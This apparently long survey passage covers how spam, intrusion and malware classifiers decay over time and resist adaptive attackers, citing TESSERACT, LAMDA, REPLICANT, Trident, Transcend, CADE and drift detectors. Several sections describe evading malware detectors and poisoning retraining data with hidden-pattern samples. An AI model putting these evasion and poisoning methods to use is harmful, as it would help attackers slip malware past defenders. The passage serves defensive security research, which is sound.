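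The design works best against attackers who learn only by probing. But spammers also receive ordinary mail, and could imitate all of its features without knowing which ones the hidden model uses.

### Gmail changes the prices

Google's changes to Gmail show both sides of the game. In late 2023 the company introduced RETVec, a new way of converting text into numbers for its classifiers (Amadeo, 2023, *Gmail's AI-powered spam detection is its biggest security upgrade in years*). According to 9to5Google, RETVec improved spam detection by 38% and targets tricks such as invisible characters and symbols that look like letters. These are among the easiest changes for a sender to make, because the reader barely notices them. If they no longer lower the spam score, the sender has to alter the message itself, which is harder.

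A year later Google added a large language model trained on spam, phishing and malware, which it said blocked 20% more spam. In the announcement, *Email scams surge over the holiday*, Wen (2024) already expected a second wave of attacks as "attackers adjust and try new things".

Language models also make it easier to reword spam. In June 2026 Google sued a suspected Chinese cybercrime group, alleging that it used Google's Gemini model to help build spam, according to Claims Journal's *Scammers Used Gemini AI to Help Build Spam Messages, Google Says* (2026). Dalvi's model penalizes the sender for every synonym, but a sender with a language model can reword a whole message with almost no effort.

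One answer is to rely on features that rewording can't change, such as the sender's identity. *Gmail is making it a little harder for you to ignore political fundraising emails* (Horne, 2026) reports that since 8 September 2026, verified American political committees have been able to bypass Gmail's usual spam filtering if they meet security requirements and keep their spam rate below 0.3%. Wording no longer affects the filter's decision for these senders, but they could lose the exemption if they annoy too many recipients.

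### When attacker and defender both learn

Researchers can also leave out the costs and let two programs find their strategies by trial and error. *Adapting Under Fire* (Rivas, Saika and colleagues, 2025) does this for network intrusion detection. A "red agent" alters malicious data packets so that the detector accepts them, for example by changing how long a packet may stay in the network, while trying to keep the attack working. A "blue agent" chooses how to update the detector. The two take turns, each facing the other's latest version.

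The red agent used one of three learning methods, and the results depended more on the data than on the method. On traffic recorded in 2017, the first attack cut the detector's accuracy from 96–98% to 64–69%. After the blue agent updated the detector, accuracy started at 92–96% and the next attack cut it only to 76–78%, so the detector had gained some lasting resistance.

On newer traffic from a network of household devices, the update did not make the classifier more resistant to the next attack. The first attack cut accuracy, averaged over the categories, from 93–98% to 68–70%. The update raised it to only 80–86%, and the next attack cut it to 66–68%, slightly lower than the first had. The paper's headline result, a 30% gain in accuracy from two or three updates with 25 to 30 examples each, is weak evidence of how long such a gain lasts against an attacker who responds.

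The blue agent had four ways to update the detector. Labelling the examples on which the detector was least certain earned the highest average reward, and labelling a few at random earned nearly as much. Letting the detector label new packets itself whenever it was confident did by far the worst. A packet that fools the detector may get a confident wrong label, and training on that label reinforces the mistake. Rivas and colleagues recommend labelling small random samples to organisations short of time, because an overconfident detector may report too few uncertain cases to learn from.

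Before choosing an update, the blue agent could also see the detector's current accuracy and its rates of false alarms and missed attacks, which a real security team would not know. The researchers acknowledge that analysts often label the harmful packets only after the attack is over.

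## Android malware detectors tested in time order

Android malware comes from real attackers, whereas researchers simulated most of the attackers in the spam and intrusion experiments. The public archive AndroZoo holds more than 25 million dated Android apps, so researchers can train a detector on one year's apps and test it on later ones. The detectors use only two categories, malware and benign. Most rely on static features, which a program can read from an app's files without running the app, such as the permissions the app requests and the Android functions it calls.

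*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) showed that researchers' test designs had inflated the published F1 scores of Android malware detectors. Those scores had reached 0.99 by 2018, which made malware detection look like a solved problem.

### Training on the future

Pendlebury and colleagues re-ran two well-known detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. They counted an app as malware if at least four antivirus programs on the scanning service VirusTotal flagged it, and as benign if none did.

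Earlier tests shuffled apps from all years before splitting them into training and test sets. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, so a shuffled training set probably contains at least one member of every family in the test set. A deployed detector, however, must also classify malware from families that appeared after it was trained.

The other problem was the share of malware in the test data. MaMaDroid's best published score came from a test set that was 86% malware, while estimates of the real share on Android range from 6% to about 19%. A test with so few benign apps produces few false alarms, which makes precision higher than it would be in use.

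| Test design | Drebin, F1 | MaMaDroid, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, 90% malware | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Shuffled, 10% malware | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Time order, 90% malware | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Time order, 10% malware | 0.58 | 0.32 |

When 90% of the apps are malware, a program that called every app malware would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.9, which gives an F1 of 0.95. Drebin does no better, with an F1 of 0.94, even though both detectors seem to hold up over time at this proportion of malware.

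The paper sets three rules for a fair test:

1. Every training app must be older than every test app.
2. The benign and malicious apps in each test period must come from the same stretch of time. Otherwise the detector can learn to tell old apps from new ones, for example by the Android functions they call. When Pendlebury and colleagues broke this rule, Drebin scored 0.77 instead of 0.58.
3. The share of malware in the test must match the share in real use, which they put at 10% for Android.

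The third rule still lets developers choose the mix of malware and benign apps in the training set. Training MaMaDroid on a set with 50% malware instead of 10% reduced the number of malware apps it missed from 5,689 to 2,689, but raised its false alarms from 274 to 4,160.

### The area under time

A detector that starts well and decays needs more than one F1 score to describe it. Pendlebury and colleagues divide the test into N periods, usually months, and calculate the area under the performance curve:

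AUT = [1/(N − 1)] × sum over k from 1 to N − 1 of [f(k) + f(k + 1)]/2

Here f(k) is the score in period k, usually F1. Suppose a detector scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4 in four periods. The averages of neighbouring periods are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.45, which add up to 1.85. Dividing by 3 gives an AUT of about 0.62. The plain average of the four scores is slightly higher, at 0.625, because AUT gives the first and last periods half the weight of the others.

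A detector that scored 0.62 in every period would have the same AUT, and so would one whose four scores came in reverse order. Readers therefore need to see the curve as well as the AUT.

Over 24 months, Drebin's AUT was 0.58 and MaMaDroid's was 0.32. A neural network that used Drebin's features reached 0.64, although Drebin did better for the first few months. MaMaDroid had the best published scores of the three but performed worst in this test. Pendlebury and colleagues suspect that it had learned patterns of calls between functions, which quickly went out of date.

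### When two fair tests disagree

Following the rules for time-ordered testing does not guarantee a reliable score. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) compared two datasets that followed the rules and covered the same years. All five detectors it tested scored higher on one dataset than on the other.

Part of the explanation is what they call temporal luck. On one dataset, the detector MalScan had an AUT of 0.42 when trained on data from 2015 and tested on data from 2016, but 0.83 when trained on 2017 and tested on 2018. They recommend repeating the test from several starting years and reporting the average AUT with its spread.

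Detection scores also depend on which store the apps come from. HCC, the strongest of the five detectors overall, scored 0.81 when both training and test apps came from Google Play, but 0.26 when the test apps came from other stores. When the benign apps came from Google Play and the malware from elsewhere, HCC scored 0.94, but its score fell to 0.08 when the researchers swapped the stores in the test. It had mostly learned to recognise the store, which is another case of shortcut learning.

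Chow and colleagues found that 95% of the datasets they surveyed broke at least three of their recommendations.

### LAMDA: a million apps from 2013 to 2025

The longest public test so far is LAMDA, a dataset of 1,008,381 apps from 2013 to 2025, with 2015 missing. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, trained four standard classifiers on apps from 2013 and 2014 and never updated them. The table gives the results for LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees:

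| Test apps | F1 | Malware missed | Benign apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 | 97.5 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 59.5 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 47.2 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The detector went from missing almost no malware to missing most of it, while false alarms became slightly rarer. A security team that judged the detector by complaints about blocked apps would have thought it was improving.

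The decline was not steady. Scores fell sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovered somewhat from 2019 to 2022, and fell again in 2024.

The last fall probably has more than one cause. Haque and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of malicious and benign apps, which breaks the third TESSERACT rule, and in recent years they couldn't find enough malware to keep the balance. Malware makes up 15% of the 2023 apps, under 2% of the 2024 apps, and 23 of almost 45,000 apps from 2025. At the average rates in the table, the 2025 apps would produce about 580 false alarms and 8 correct ones. F1 for that year would be close to zero even if malware had stopped changing in 2018. The share of malware missed doesn't depend on the ratio of malicious to benign apps, so it is better evidence of drift than F1.

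### What changes in the programs

Some of the change has nothing to do with evading detectors. Google updates Android's programming interfaces, the functions through which apps use the phone, and developers of all kinds of apps adopt the new ones and drop the old. Malware families also come and go, and only ten appear in LAMDA in every year up to 2024. However, companies in the industry told Chow and colleagues that they still see old malware circulating years after it first appeared.

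Other changes are meant to disguise the malware. To hinder analysis, a trojan called SoumniBot scrambles its manifest, the file that declares an app's permissions and components.

A single change can also serve both purposes. *CITADEL* (Haque, Kamol and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of malware that first sends stolen data by text message and later by encrypted web request. The malware still steals data, but a static detector that relied on the permission to send text messages can no longer use that permission to identify it.

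The correct labels can also change, which is concept drift in the strict sense. LAMDA rechecked its malware from 2017 against newer VirusTotal results, and 5.2% of the apps now counted as benign.

### Paying for a few labels each month

Active learning means choosing a few new inputs for experts to label and then retraining on them. In malware detection, this cycle usually runs monthly. The detector classifies the month's apps, a selection rule picks the most useful ones, analysts label them, and the developers retrain the detector. The most common rule picks the apps the detector is least certain about. *DRMD* (2025) notes that developers can also use the same uncertainty measures to set an app aside for inspection instead of classifying it.

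Pendlebury and colleagues measured how much the labels improved detection over 24 months. The last column is based on an estimate they cite that an average company can label 80 apps a day by hand.

| Share of new apps labelled | Labels | Drebin, AUT | MaMaDroid, AUT | Days of labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 1% | 709 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 9 |
| 5% | 3,589 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 45 |
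| 10% | 7,189 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 90 |
| All | 71,988 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 900 |

For Drebin, the first 1% of labels brought more than half the gain of labelling everything. Labelling everything would take 900 days, longer than the test lasted, and would still leave Drebin well below the 0.91 of the shuffled test. The extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), also warns that retrained classifiers may not stay consistent over time.

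According to the CITADEL paper, about 300,000 new Android malware samples appear every month, far more than this dataset contains. At 80 a day, a company could label about 2,400 of them, or 0.8%. Antivirus vendors may also take weeks to agree on a label for a new variant.

Later methods are designed to get more out of each label. *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2023) trains a network to place apps from the same malware family close together, then uses those placements to judge which new apps' classifications are most uncertain. *The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection* (2024) explains that this method starts each month's retraining from the previous model instead of from scratch. In tests by the CITADEL team, the method had an F1 of 92.4% on a seven-year dataset but 43% on LAMDA.

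CITADEL also learns from unlabelled apps. It represents each app as a string of ones and zeros that show which features the app has. It flips about 1% of these digits at random, and the model predicts a label for the result. If the model is at least 95% confident, training pushes it to give the same label to a version of the app with 5% of the digits flipped. This keeps the model from relying too heavily on any one feature, such as the text-message permission. Analysts still label some apps each month, chosen because the model is unsure of them or because they look unlike anything labelled before. CITADEL scored 77.7% on LAMDA, about 13 points above the best earlier method.

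Training a model on its own predictions can reinforce its mistakes, as happened in the network-intrusion experiment by Rivas and colleagues. According to *ADAPT* (2025), which uses this method for malware detection, the method can delay the effects of drift, but real labels may eventually become necessary.

### REPLICANT: a detector can keep up and still be easy to fool

Active learning updates a detector using malware from the previous month. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) asked in *REPLICANT* whether it also helps against an attacker who modifies malware to evade that specific detector.

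The attacking program, REPLICANT, transplants pieces of code from benign apps into a malicious one. It only adds code, so the malware still works. By trial and error, it learns a general policy for choosing which piece to add next and when to submit the result to the detector. It can use this policy on malware it has never seen.

In the black-box version of the attack, REPLICANT uses a substitute detector for practice and receives only a "malware" or "benign" label from the real one. In the white-box version, the attacker can also see the target's confidence scores. Within 20 submissions per app, the black-box version got 78.8% of the malware past the detectors, compared with 65.2% for the best earlier Android attack. It is also closer to real practice than attacks that need the detector's gradients. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 2015 which found that malware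 developers often submit drafts to public scanners such as VirusTotal and revise them until nothing flags them.

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the defender attacks the detector, adds the disguised apps that evade it to the training set with the label "malware", and retrains. McFadden and colleagues did this 15 times in a row, training a new attacker each time.

They then compared five ways of running a detector on Google Play apps from 2021 to 2024, about 10% of them malware. The scores are averages over seven kinds of detector and two training years, with each detector followed for up to three years. F1 is averaged over time and ranges from 0 to 100. Evasion is the share of otherwise detected malware that REPLICANT got past the detector.

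| How the detector is maintained | F1 | White-box evasion | Black-box evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Active learning, 400 labels a month | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Adversarial training at the start | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training at the start, then active learning | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Active learning with a round of adversarial training each month | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

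Without updates, the detectors' F1 score was 80.4 in the first month and averaged 26.7 over the whole period. Active learning almost doubled that average but did little against the attack, while adversarial training made the attack less effective but did little to raise the average. McFadden and colleagues call resistance to drift and resistance to attack largely orthogonal, meaning that progress on one brings little progress on the other.

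This is because the two kinds of training data cover different changes. The 400 apps that analysts label each month include new interfaces and new families, but no malware containing REPLICANT's transplants. The simulated attacks disguise malware from the training period, so they include none of next year's families. When the researchers hardened a detector once and then updated it only with ordinary apps, evasion rose back to about 20%, so the updates had partly undone the hardening.

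The combined method avoids this by attacking the newly collected malware every month and adding the disguised copies to the update. It needs no extra labels because the copies are still malware, but training a new attacker each month takes computing time.

The 0.6% evasion rate covers only malware that the detectors recognised before it was disguised, so it doesn't mean that the detector catches 99.4% of all malware. With an F1 of 49, the combined method still makes many mistakes on ordinary apps, and malware authors don't need REPLICANT if the detector already misses their new program.

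The attacker in this comparison also kept the policy it had learned at the beginning, while the defender updated every month. In a separate test, an attacker that could train against the hardened detectors got 9.9% of the malware past them, instead of 0.1%.

McFadden and colleagues used adversarial training to harden detectors against half of the available code pieces. An attacker limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, while an attacker with the full set succeeded 91.3% of the time. Adversarial training therefore also goes out of date when attackers find a kind of disguise that the defender did not simulate.

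The F1 scores are low compared with the older ones. The 400 monthly labels cover about 8.5% of the apps, and labeling the same share gave Drebin an AUT of about 0.8 in 2015 and 2016. Some of the difference arises because McFadden and colleagues follow Chow's advice and count an app as malware if as few as two antivirus programs flag it, which brings in harder cases. Under this definition, the detectors missed 63.8% of the malware from 2022, compared with 46.9% under the older threshold of four.

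### Trident: rules about what a program does

Detectors also need fewer updates if they use features that change more slowly. Malware authors can alter a file's size, strings and structure without changing what the program does. Changing its behaviour is harder, because the malware still has to steal data or survive a restart.

Saul and colleagues built Trident on this idea. They tested it on Windows programs, so its scores can't be compared directly with the Android ones. Each program first runs in a sandbox, an isolated computer that records which files, settings and network connections the program touches.

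Google's language model Gemini 3 Pro read the records and, when asked directly for a verdict, caught 96.2% of the malware but also flagged 8.8% of harmless programs. If one program in 100 were malware, it would raise about nine false alarms for every piece of malware it caught.

The researchers therefore had the model write rules that they could check. It produced 13,998 rules from 4,307 malicious programs, each describing one suspicious behaviour. The researchers discarded every rule that matched any of 7,006 harmless programs or failed to run properly, which left 8,648. One discarded rule flagged changes to a computer's internet proxy settings, which 2.3% of the harmless programs also made.

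Trident takes a majority vote among the rules, a conventional classifier that uses static features, and the language model's own verdict. The team built it with programs from up to September 2019 and tested it on the following 12 months:

| Detector | Recall | False alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static classifier, never updated | 0.936 | 0.10% | 0.966 |
| Static classifier, retrained monthly with 1% new labels | 0.958 | 0.08% | 0.978 |
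| Trident, never updated | 0.964 | 0.03% | 0.982 |

The averages understate Trident's benefit. Over the year, the static classifier's F1 fell from 0.975 to 0.91, while Trident's stayed at about 0.975. In September 2020, the static classifier missed 15.3% of malware from families it had trained on, while the rules, with the language model deciding uncertain cases, missed 3.4%. This combination also missed less malware from new families than the static classifier in 11 of the 12 months. One new family, fynloski, first appeared four months after training. The static classifier classified a sample of it as benign, but several rules detected it because older families had behaved in the same way.

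The language model might have read about this malware during its own training, which ended years after 2020. To check, Saul and colleagues wrote new rules from malware first seen in 2026 and tested them on other malware from that year. The rules caught 93.9%, close to the 94.2% that rules alone caught in the main test, so memorised answers don't explain the result. The check doesn't measure drift, however, because the training and test programs came from the same year.

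A year is also a short test compared with LAMDA's twelve, and all the malware in the main test predates the rules, so its writers had no reason to evade them. Malware writers trying to evade the rules would probably start with the sandbox. Most of the malware that the rules missed had left very short records, sometimes because it crashed, and some malware detects that it is in a sandbox and does nothing there. Running each program can also take five minutes or more, so Saul and colleagues expect a working system to use faster methods on the easy cases first.

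## Deciding which single inputs a malware classifier should refuse

A detector that passes hard cases to a slower method or a human analyst needs a rule for picking them out. Tests on whole batches of inputs can show that something has changed, but not which program to hold back. In classification with rejection, the system either accepts the classifier's label for each program or refuses it and quarantines the program.

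A classifier can be confident about a program from a family it wasn't trained on, so refusing programs only when its confidence is low can miss unfamiliar malware. Softmax only compares the known categories with one another, which is why the tank detector called a hovercraft a truck. Jordaney (2019), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Evolving Threats*, trained a classifier to sort Windows malware into families, leaving out a family called Tracur, and then tested it on Tracur programs. The classifier used decision trees instead of softmax, but it also divided 100% of the probability among the families it knew, and it gave some Tracur programs a probability above 50% of belonging to one of them.

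### From a strangeness score to a p-value

Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues (2017), in *Transcend*, proposed comparing each new program with known members of the category that the classifier has chosen for it. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending TRANSCEND*, worked out the theory behind the method and built a faster version, Transcendent. Its simplest form works as follows:

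1. The developers choose a nonconformity score, which is higher the less a program resembles the other members of its category. It can be the distance from the category's average member, or just the classifier's probability with a minus sign in front.
2. They set aside some labelled programs that the classifier does not train on, called the calibration set, and compute the score of each.
3. When a new program arrives, the classifier labels it and the system computes its score.
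4. The system compares that score with the scores of the calibration programs in the same category:

   p = (number of calibration programs at least as strange as the new one) / (number of calibration programs)

5. If p is below the category's threshold, the system refuses the label.

Suppose the classifier assigns a program to the Ramnit family with a probability of 60%. Of the 100 Ramnit programs in the calibration set, only three got a probability of 60% or less, so p is 0.03. At a threshold of 0.05, the system refuses the program. In a more varied family, 30 of 100 calibration programs might have a probability that low. Then p would be 0.30, and the system would accept a label with the same 60% probability.

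In the Tracur experiment, the p-values were all close to zero, even though Jordaney computed them from the same probabilities, some of which looked convincing on their own.

The thresholds depend on what the security team wants. In Jordaney's design, the team fixes either the share of accepted labels that must be correct or the share of programs it is willing to inspect, and the method optimizes the other. Barbero and colleagues searched for thresholds that maximized F1 on the accepted calibration apps while refusing less than 15% of all calibration apps.

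The original Transcend had to train a new classifier for every calibration example, which would have taken about 1.9 years of processor time on the data that Barbero and colleagues used. Setting aside a single calibration set cut this to 11.5 hours. A third version took about 36 hours. It divides the training data into ten parts, trains ten classifiers, each calibrated on a different part, and accepts a label only if most of the ten classifiers accept it.

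### Four years of refusals on Android apps

Barbero and colleagues trained the Drebin detector on apps from 2014 and tested it, without updates, on apps from the next 48 months. About 10% of the apps were malware. The table shows F1 averaged over time (the AUT measure from the TESSERACT study). A good refusal rule should result in a high score for accepted apps and a low one for refused apps.

| Rule for refusing | All apps | Accepted apps | Refused apps |
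|---|---|---|---|
| p-value, one calibration set | 0.440 | 0.762 | 0.000 |
| p-value, vote of ten classifiers | 0.483 | 0.950 | 0.064 |
| Probability, one calibration set | 0.405 | 0.388 | 0.426 |
| Probability, vote of ten classifiers | 0.455 | 0.532 | 0.410 |

With one calibration set, the probability rule did more harm than good, since the labels it refused were slightly better than the ones it accepted. The p-value rule, also with one calibration set, kept F1 on accepted apps above 0.8 for two years. According to the researchers, this doubled the model's useful life.

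The F1 score of zero in the first row means only that the classifier would have caught none of the refused malware. Barbero and colleagues take it to mean that the classifier would have misclassified every refused app, but F1 doesn't count harmless apps that a classifier correctly calls harmless. The system refused about 26 of roughly 130 apps a day. Only about 13 of the 130 were malware, so at least about half of the refused apps must have been harmless.

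The p-value's advantage over the probability probably comes from where calibration puts the thresholds, not from extra information in the p-value. Within a category, p-values rank programs in the same order as the scores they come from, so any threshold on the p-value accepts the same programs as some threshold on the score. For this kind of classifier, the probability usually follows the same order too.

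The gap between the two rules was smaller where files changed less. On PDF files collected over five weeks in 2012, refusing by probability worked much better than it had on the Android apps. Among Windows programs from 2017, unfamiliar malware surged in the sixth month. The p-value rule refused more programs and kept the number of accepted errors from rising, but the probability rule failed to do this.

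These tests are more realistic than the original one, in which Jordaney and colleagues trained on one collection of Android apps and tested on another. By one measure of distance between distributions, the malware in those two collections differed almost four times as much as the malware in the later study's training and test periods. This would have made unfamiliar programs easier to spot.

### CADE learns the distance from labelled families

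A p-value is only as reliable as the score used to compute it, and a distance score is hard to define for programs with thousands of features. Two members of one family may differ in hundreds of features unrelated to what the malware does. In *CADE* (2021), Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to measure distance, using programs that analysts had already labelled by family.

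The network is an autoencoder, which compresses each program into a few numbers and learns to reconstruct the original features from them. In the Android test there were seven numbers, which serve as coordinates on a map. Training also adds a penalty for each pair of programs, depending on their distance d on the map:

- same family: d²
- different families: (m − d)² if d is less than m, otherwise 0

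Here m is a margin that the developers choose. If m is 10, two programs at a distance of 3 add a penalty of 9 if they belong to the same family and 49 if they don't. Training therefore draws each family into a tight cluster and pushes the clusters apart.

To judge a new program, CADE measures its distance from the centre of each family and compares it with the distances of the family's known members:

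strangeness = |distance − median distance of members| / typical deviation from that median

CADE flags a program if its strangeness is above 3.5 for every family. Suppose a program lies at a distance of 4 from the centres of two families. The first family's members have a median distance of 2 and a typical deviation of 0.4, so the program's strangeness is 5. The second family has a median of 3 and a deviation of 1, so the strangeness is only 1. CADE doesn't flag the program, because it could plausibly belong to the second family.

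CADE also identifies the features that make a flagged program unusual. It takes the most central member of the nearest family and looks for a small set of features that would bring the flagged program close to the family's centre if copied from that member. For one program from the Android family FakeDoc, it selected 42 of more than 1,000 features. Many concerned reading and sending text messages, and one was permission to disable the screen lock. This fits what analysts know about FakeDoc, which signs victims up for paid services by text message.

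Yang and colleagues left each of eight Android families out of training in turn and tested whether CADE could detect its members. CADE's average F1 was 0.96, compared with 0.80 for Transcend and 0.72 for an ordinary autoencoder trained without the family labels. On network attacks, CADE scored 0.96 and Transcend 0.65.

Transcend might have done better with a different set-up. Barbero and colleagues object that the comparison with CADE used an arbitrary nonconformity score and left out Transcend's thresholds. The score was the negated softmax probability, which the CADE paper itself describes as misleading for new families. The two methods could also be combined by using CADE's learned distance as Transcend's nonconformity score.

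Programs from new families were also unusually common in the Android test. When the researchers left the largest family, FakeInstaller, out of training, its 925 programs outnumbered the known families' test programs by about two to one. Even so, by the time an analyst working down CADE's list had found all 925, 18% of the programs inspected were false alarms. Many of these false alarms were new variants of two known families that had few early examples in the training set. If fewer programs came from new families, false alarms would make up a larger share of those inspected.

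A test on Windows malware from the security company Blue Hexagon was harder. The training set contained only the largest families, and the test covered the following month:

| Known families | Precision | Recall | F1 | New families detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 161 of 165 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 153 of 160 |
| 15 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 140 of 155 |

Adding known families made the task harder because some of their new variants were further from their old variants than the new families were. A real company would have to recognise hundreds of families, but the researchers could not find a suitable dataset to test more than 15.

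*Going Proactive and Explanatory Against Malware Concept Drift* (2024) criticises CADE for using a separate network, which may miss changes that matter to the classifier. It also objects that many such methods need the training data during use, which is a storage and security problem for software that runs on customers' machines.

### BODMAS and families that appear after training

A detector gains more from recognising new malware families, meaning those with no examples in its training data, when they account for more of the malware it misses. The dataset released with *BODMAS* (Yang, Ciptadi and colleagues, 2021) makes it possible to measure that share. It contains 57,293 malicious Windows programs from 581 families, dated from August 2019 to September 2020, and 77,142 harmless programs. The researchers trained a detector on programs from before October 2019 and measured how much malware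 it missed in each later month.

| Test month | Known families missed | New families missed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | 3.39% | 43.04% |
| January 2020 | 2.16% | 26.97% |
| April 2020 | 2.45% | 8.05% |
| July 2020 | 5.16% | 6.80% |
| September 2020 | 5.78% | 16.35% |

In October, the detector missed new families almost 13 times as often as known ones. The gap narrowed until July, then widened again, so the danger from new families depends on which ones appear.

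A high overall score can easily hide poor detection of new malware families. The detector missed 4.77% of all malware in October, which implies that only about 3.5% of that month's malware came from new families. Missing 43% of such a small group lowers overall recall by just 1.5 percentage points. *MalBERT-Temporal*, a more recent detector trained on the pre-2020 programs in BODMAS, reached an F1 of 97.84% on the later ones, but it could have scored that high while missing nearly half of a group this small.

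In the same figures, about two thirds of the malware that the detector missed in October belonged to families it had trained on. Refusing every program from a new family, and nothing else, would have let all of that malware through.

### What drift does to the p-value

The p-value is valid only if the calibration programs and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Under that assumption, a program has roughly a 5% chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less, so the team can predict roughly what share of familiar programs it will refuse by mistake. Apps from 2014 and 2018 are not exchangeable, because both malware and ordinary software changed between those years.

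Barbero and colleagues use violations of this assumption to decide which programs the classifier should refuse. If a program's p-value is very low, it probably didn't come from the same distribution as the calibration set, so the classifier's label is suspect. This use of the p-value is reasonable but has no guarantee. As harmless apps change, the system may refuse far more than 5% of them. Malware that looks like an ordinary harmless app gets a high p-value, so the system accepts it.

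CP-Reject, an earlier method, relies on exchangeability to limit the expected number of errors. In an experiment on the Android apps, the labels it accepted were about as unreliable as the ones it refused. It worked much better on the PDF files, which had changed less.

One remedy is to keep the calibration set up to date. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, propose a method that updates the set when a separate test detects drift. Their analysis covers both sudden and gradual change, but it assumes that each example is generated independently. A malware writer who revises a program after each refusal breaks that assumption too. New calibration programs also need correct labels, which analysts have to supply.

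### How many refusals analysts can handle

The 26 refusals a day in the Android test are well below the estimated 80 programs a day that an average company can label by hand. But the test used only a sample of the apps in circulation. Jordaney cites a report from McAfee, an antivirus company, that it had to analyse a million files a day. At a threshold of 0.05, a company analysing that many would refuse about 50,000 files a day even without drift. To stay within 80 refusals, it could refuse no more than 0.008% of the files it analysed.

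Refusals also rise when analysts are likely to be busiest. In the Android test, the refusal rate started near the 15% set during calibration and rose each year as the malware changed. Barbero and colleagues recommend treating this rise as a sign that the model needs retraining. They also tried calibrating the system to refuse as few apps as possible while keeping F1 on accepted calibration apps at 0.8 or more. Refusals stayed below 10%, but F1 on accepted apps fell as drift increased. By contrast, a system that accepted a label only if all ten classifiers agreed eventually refused every app.

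The system can pass some refused programs to slower automatic tools, such as a sandbox, instead of to a person. Similarly, a website looking for fake accounts can require a CAPTCHA when its classifier is unsure, and proof of identity only when the classifier labels an account fake with high confidence. For programs that do need an analyst, CADE ranks them by their distance from the nearest family, so the analyst can start with the most unusual. Yang, Guo and colleagues also suggest grouping similar programs so that an analyst can inspect a few from each group instead of every program.

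It is unclear how much it matters which programs are labelled for retraining. In a test on Android apps from a newer collection, labelling 100 apps chosen by CADE raised a detector's F1 from 0.70 to 0.91, while labelling 100 chosen by Transcend raised it only to 0.71. On BODMAS, however, labelling 1% of each month's programs kept F1 above 97% whether the researchers chose the strangest programs, those with the least confident predictions or a random sample. CADE's test may have favoured careful selection because a single large jump separated the two collections, whereas the BODMAS detector received new labels every month.

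### Fooling the classifier and the second check

A malware writer can evade one of these systems only if the classifier labels the malware harmless and the refusal method does not rank it among the strange programs that analysts will inspect. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, tested attacks on both at once. They combined a neural-network classifier with either CADE or Transcendent and assumed that analysts would inspect as many as the 500 strangest programs in one month's data, a generous allowance equal to about 8% of the Windows programs and 12% of the Android apps in the test.

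In the evasion attacks, the attacker altered malware to make it look harmless. Larger alterations generally worked better against the classifier alone, and the largest succeeded more than 90% of the time. When CADE was used alongside the classifier, making a large alteration even larger could lower the success rate. The classifier no longer identified the altered programs as malware, but they didn't resemble any known harmless program either, so CADE ranked them among the most unusual.

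Transcendent was less likely to catch this kind of excess. In this study, its score depended on how far a program lay from the boundary between harmless and malicious, so a program far on the harmless side counted as typical even if it barely resembled real harmless software. On the Windows programs, Transcendent was much easier to fool when it used the classifier's internal representation than when it used a network like CADE's. CADE's separate network, which *Going Proactive and Explanatory Against Malware Concept Drift* considers a weakness, may therefore be an advantage against an attacker, because fooling the classifier doesn't automatically fool a network trained for a different purpose.

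The researchers also tested poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmless programs with a hidden pattern in the data that the defender uses for retraining. The updated classifier then tends to treat malware with the same pattern as harmless. Correct labelling doesn't prevent this, because the planted programs are harmless. The attack usually fooled the classifier, but planting more programs could make it less successful against the combined system. CADE's network had to tell the planted programs apart and had too little room to do so near the centre of the harmless category, so it moved programs with the pattern outward, which made them look unusual.

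The attacks did not optimise against the classifier and the refusal method together, so an attacker who did might succeed more often. But the Android tests assumed an attacker could add any feature to an app without breaking it, which probably made those attacks look easier than they would be in practice.

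## Detecting drift in a stream without labels

A rejection rule that judges inputs one at a time accepts any malware that looks like an ordinary app. A drift detector instead monitors the stream as a whole and raises an alarm when incoming data, or a model's behaviour on them, departs from a reference period. The defender can then collect labels and retrain sooner, which gives an attacker less time to exploit the outdated model. However, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) proved in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* that many common drift detectors can miss a large change entirely, and worked out which changes go undetected.

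### Monitors that count errors

The Drift Detection Method (DDM), from 2004, tracks a classifier's error rate p over n labelled inputs and its standard deviation, s = √[p(1 − p)/n]. It records the values of p and s when their sum is lowest. It gives a warning when p + s later exceeds the recorded p by twice the recorded s, and an alarm at three times. If the recorded p was 10% over 1,000 inputs, the recorded s was 0.95%, so the warning comes when p + s reaches 11.9% and the alarm when it reaches 12.8%. According to *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020), the system usually saves recent inputs after a warning and trains a new classifier on them in the background. After an alarm, the new classifier replaces the old one.

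*Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduced ADWIN, a method that doesn't require the user to guess how fast the data will change. It keeps a window of recent results and compares the older part with the newer part. If their averages differ by more than a threshold, it drops the older part. The window therefore grows while nothing changes and shrinks after a change. Bifet and Gavaldà also proved bounds on its rates of false alarms and misses.

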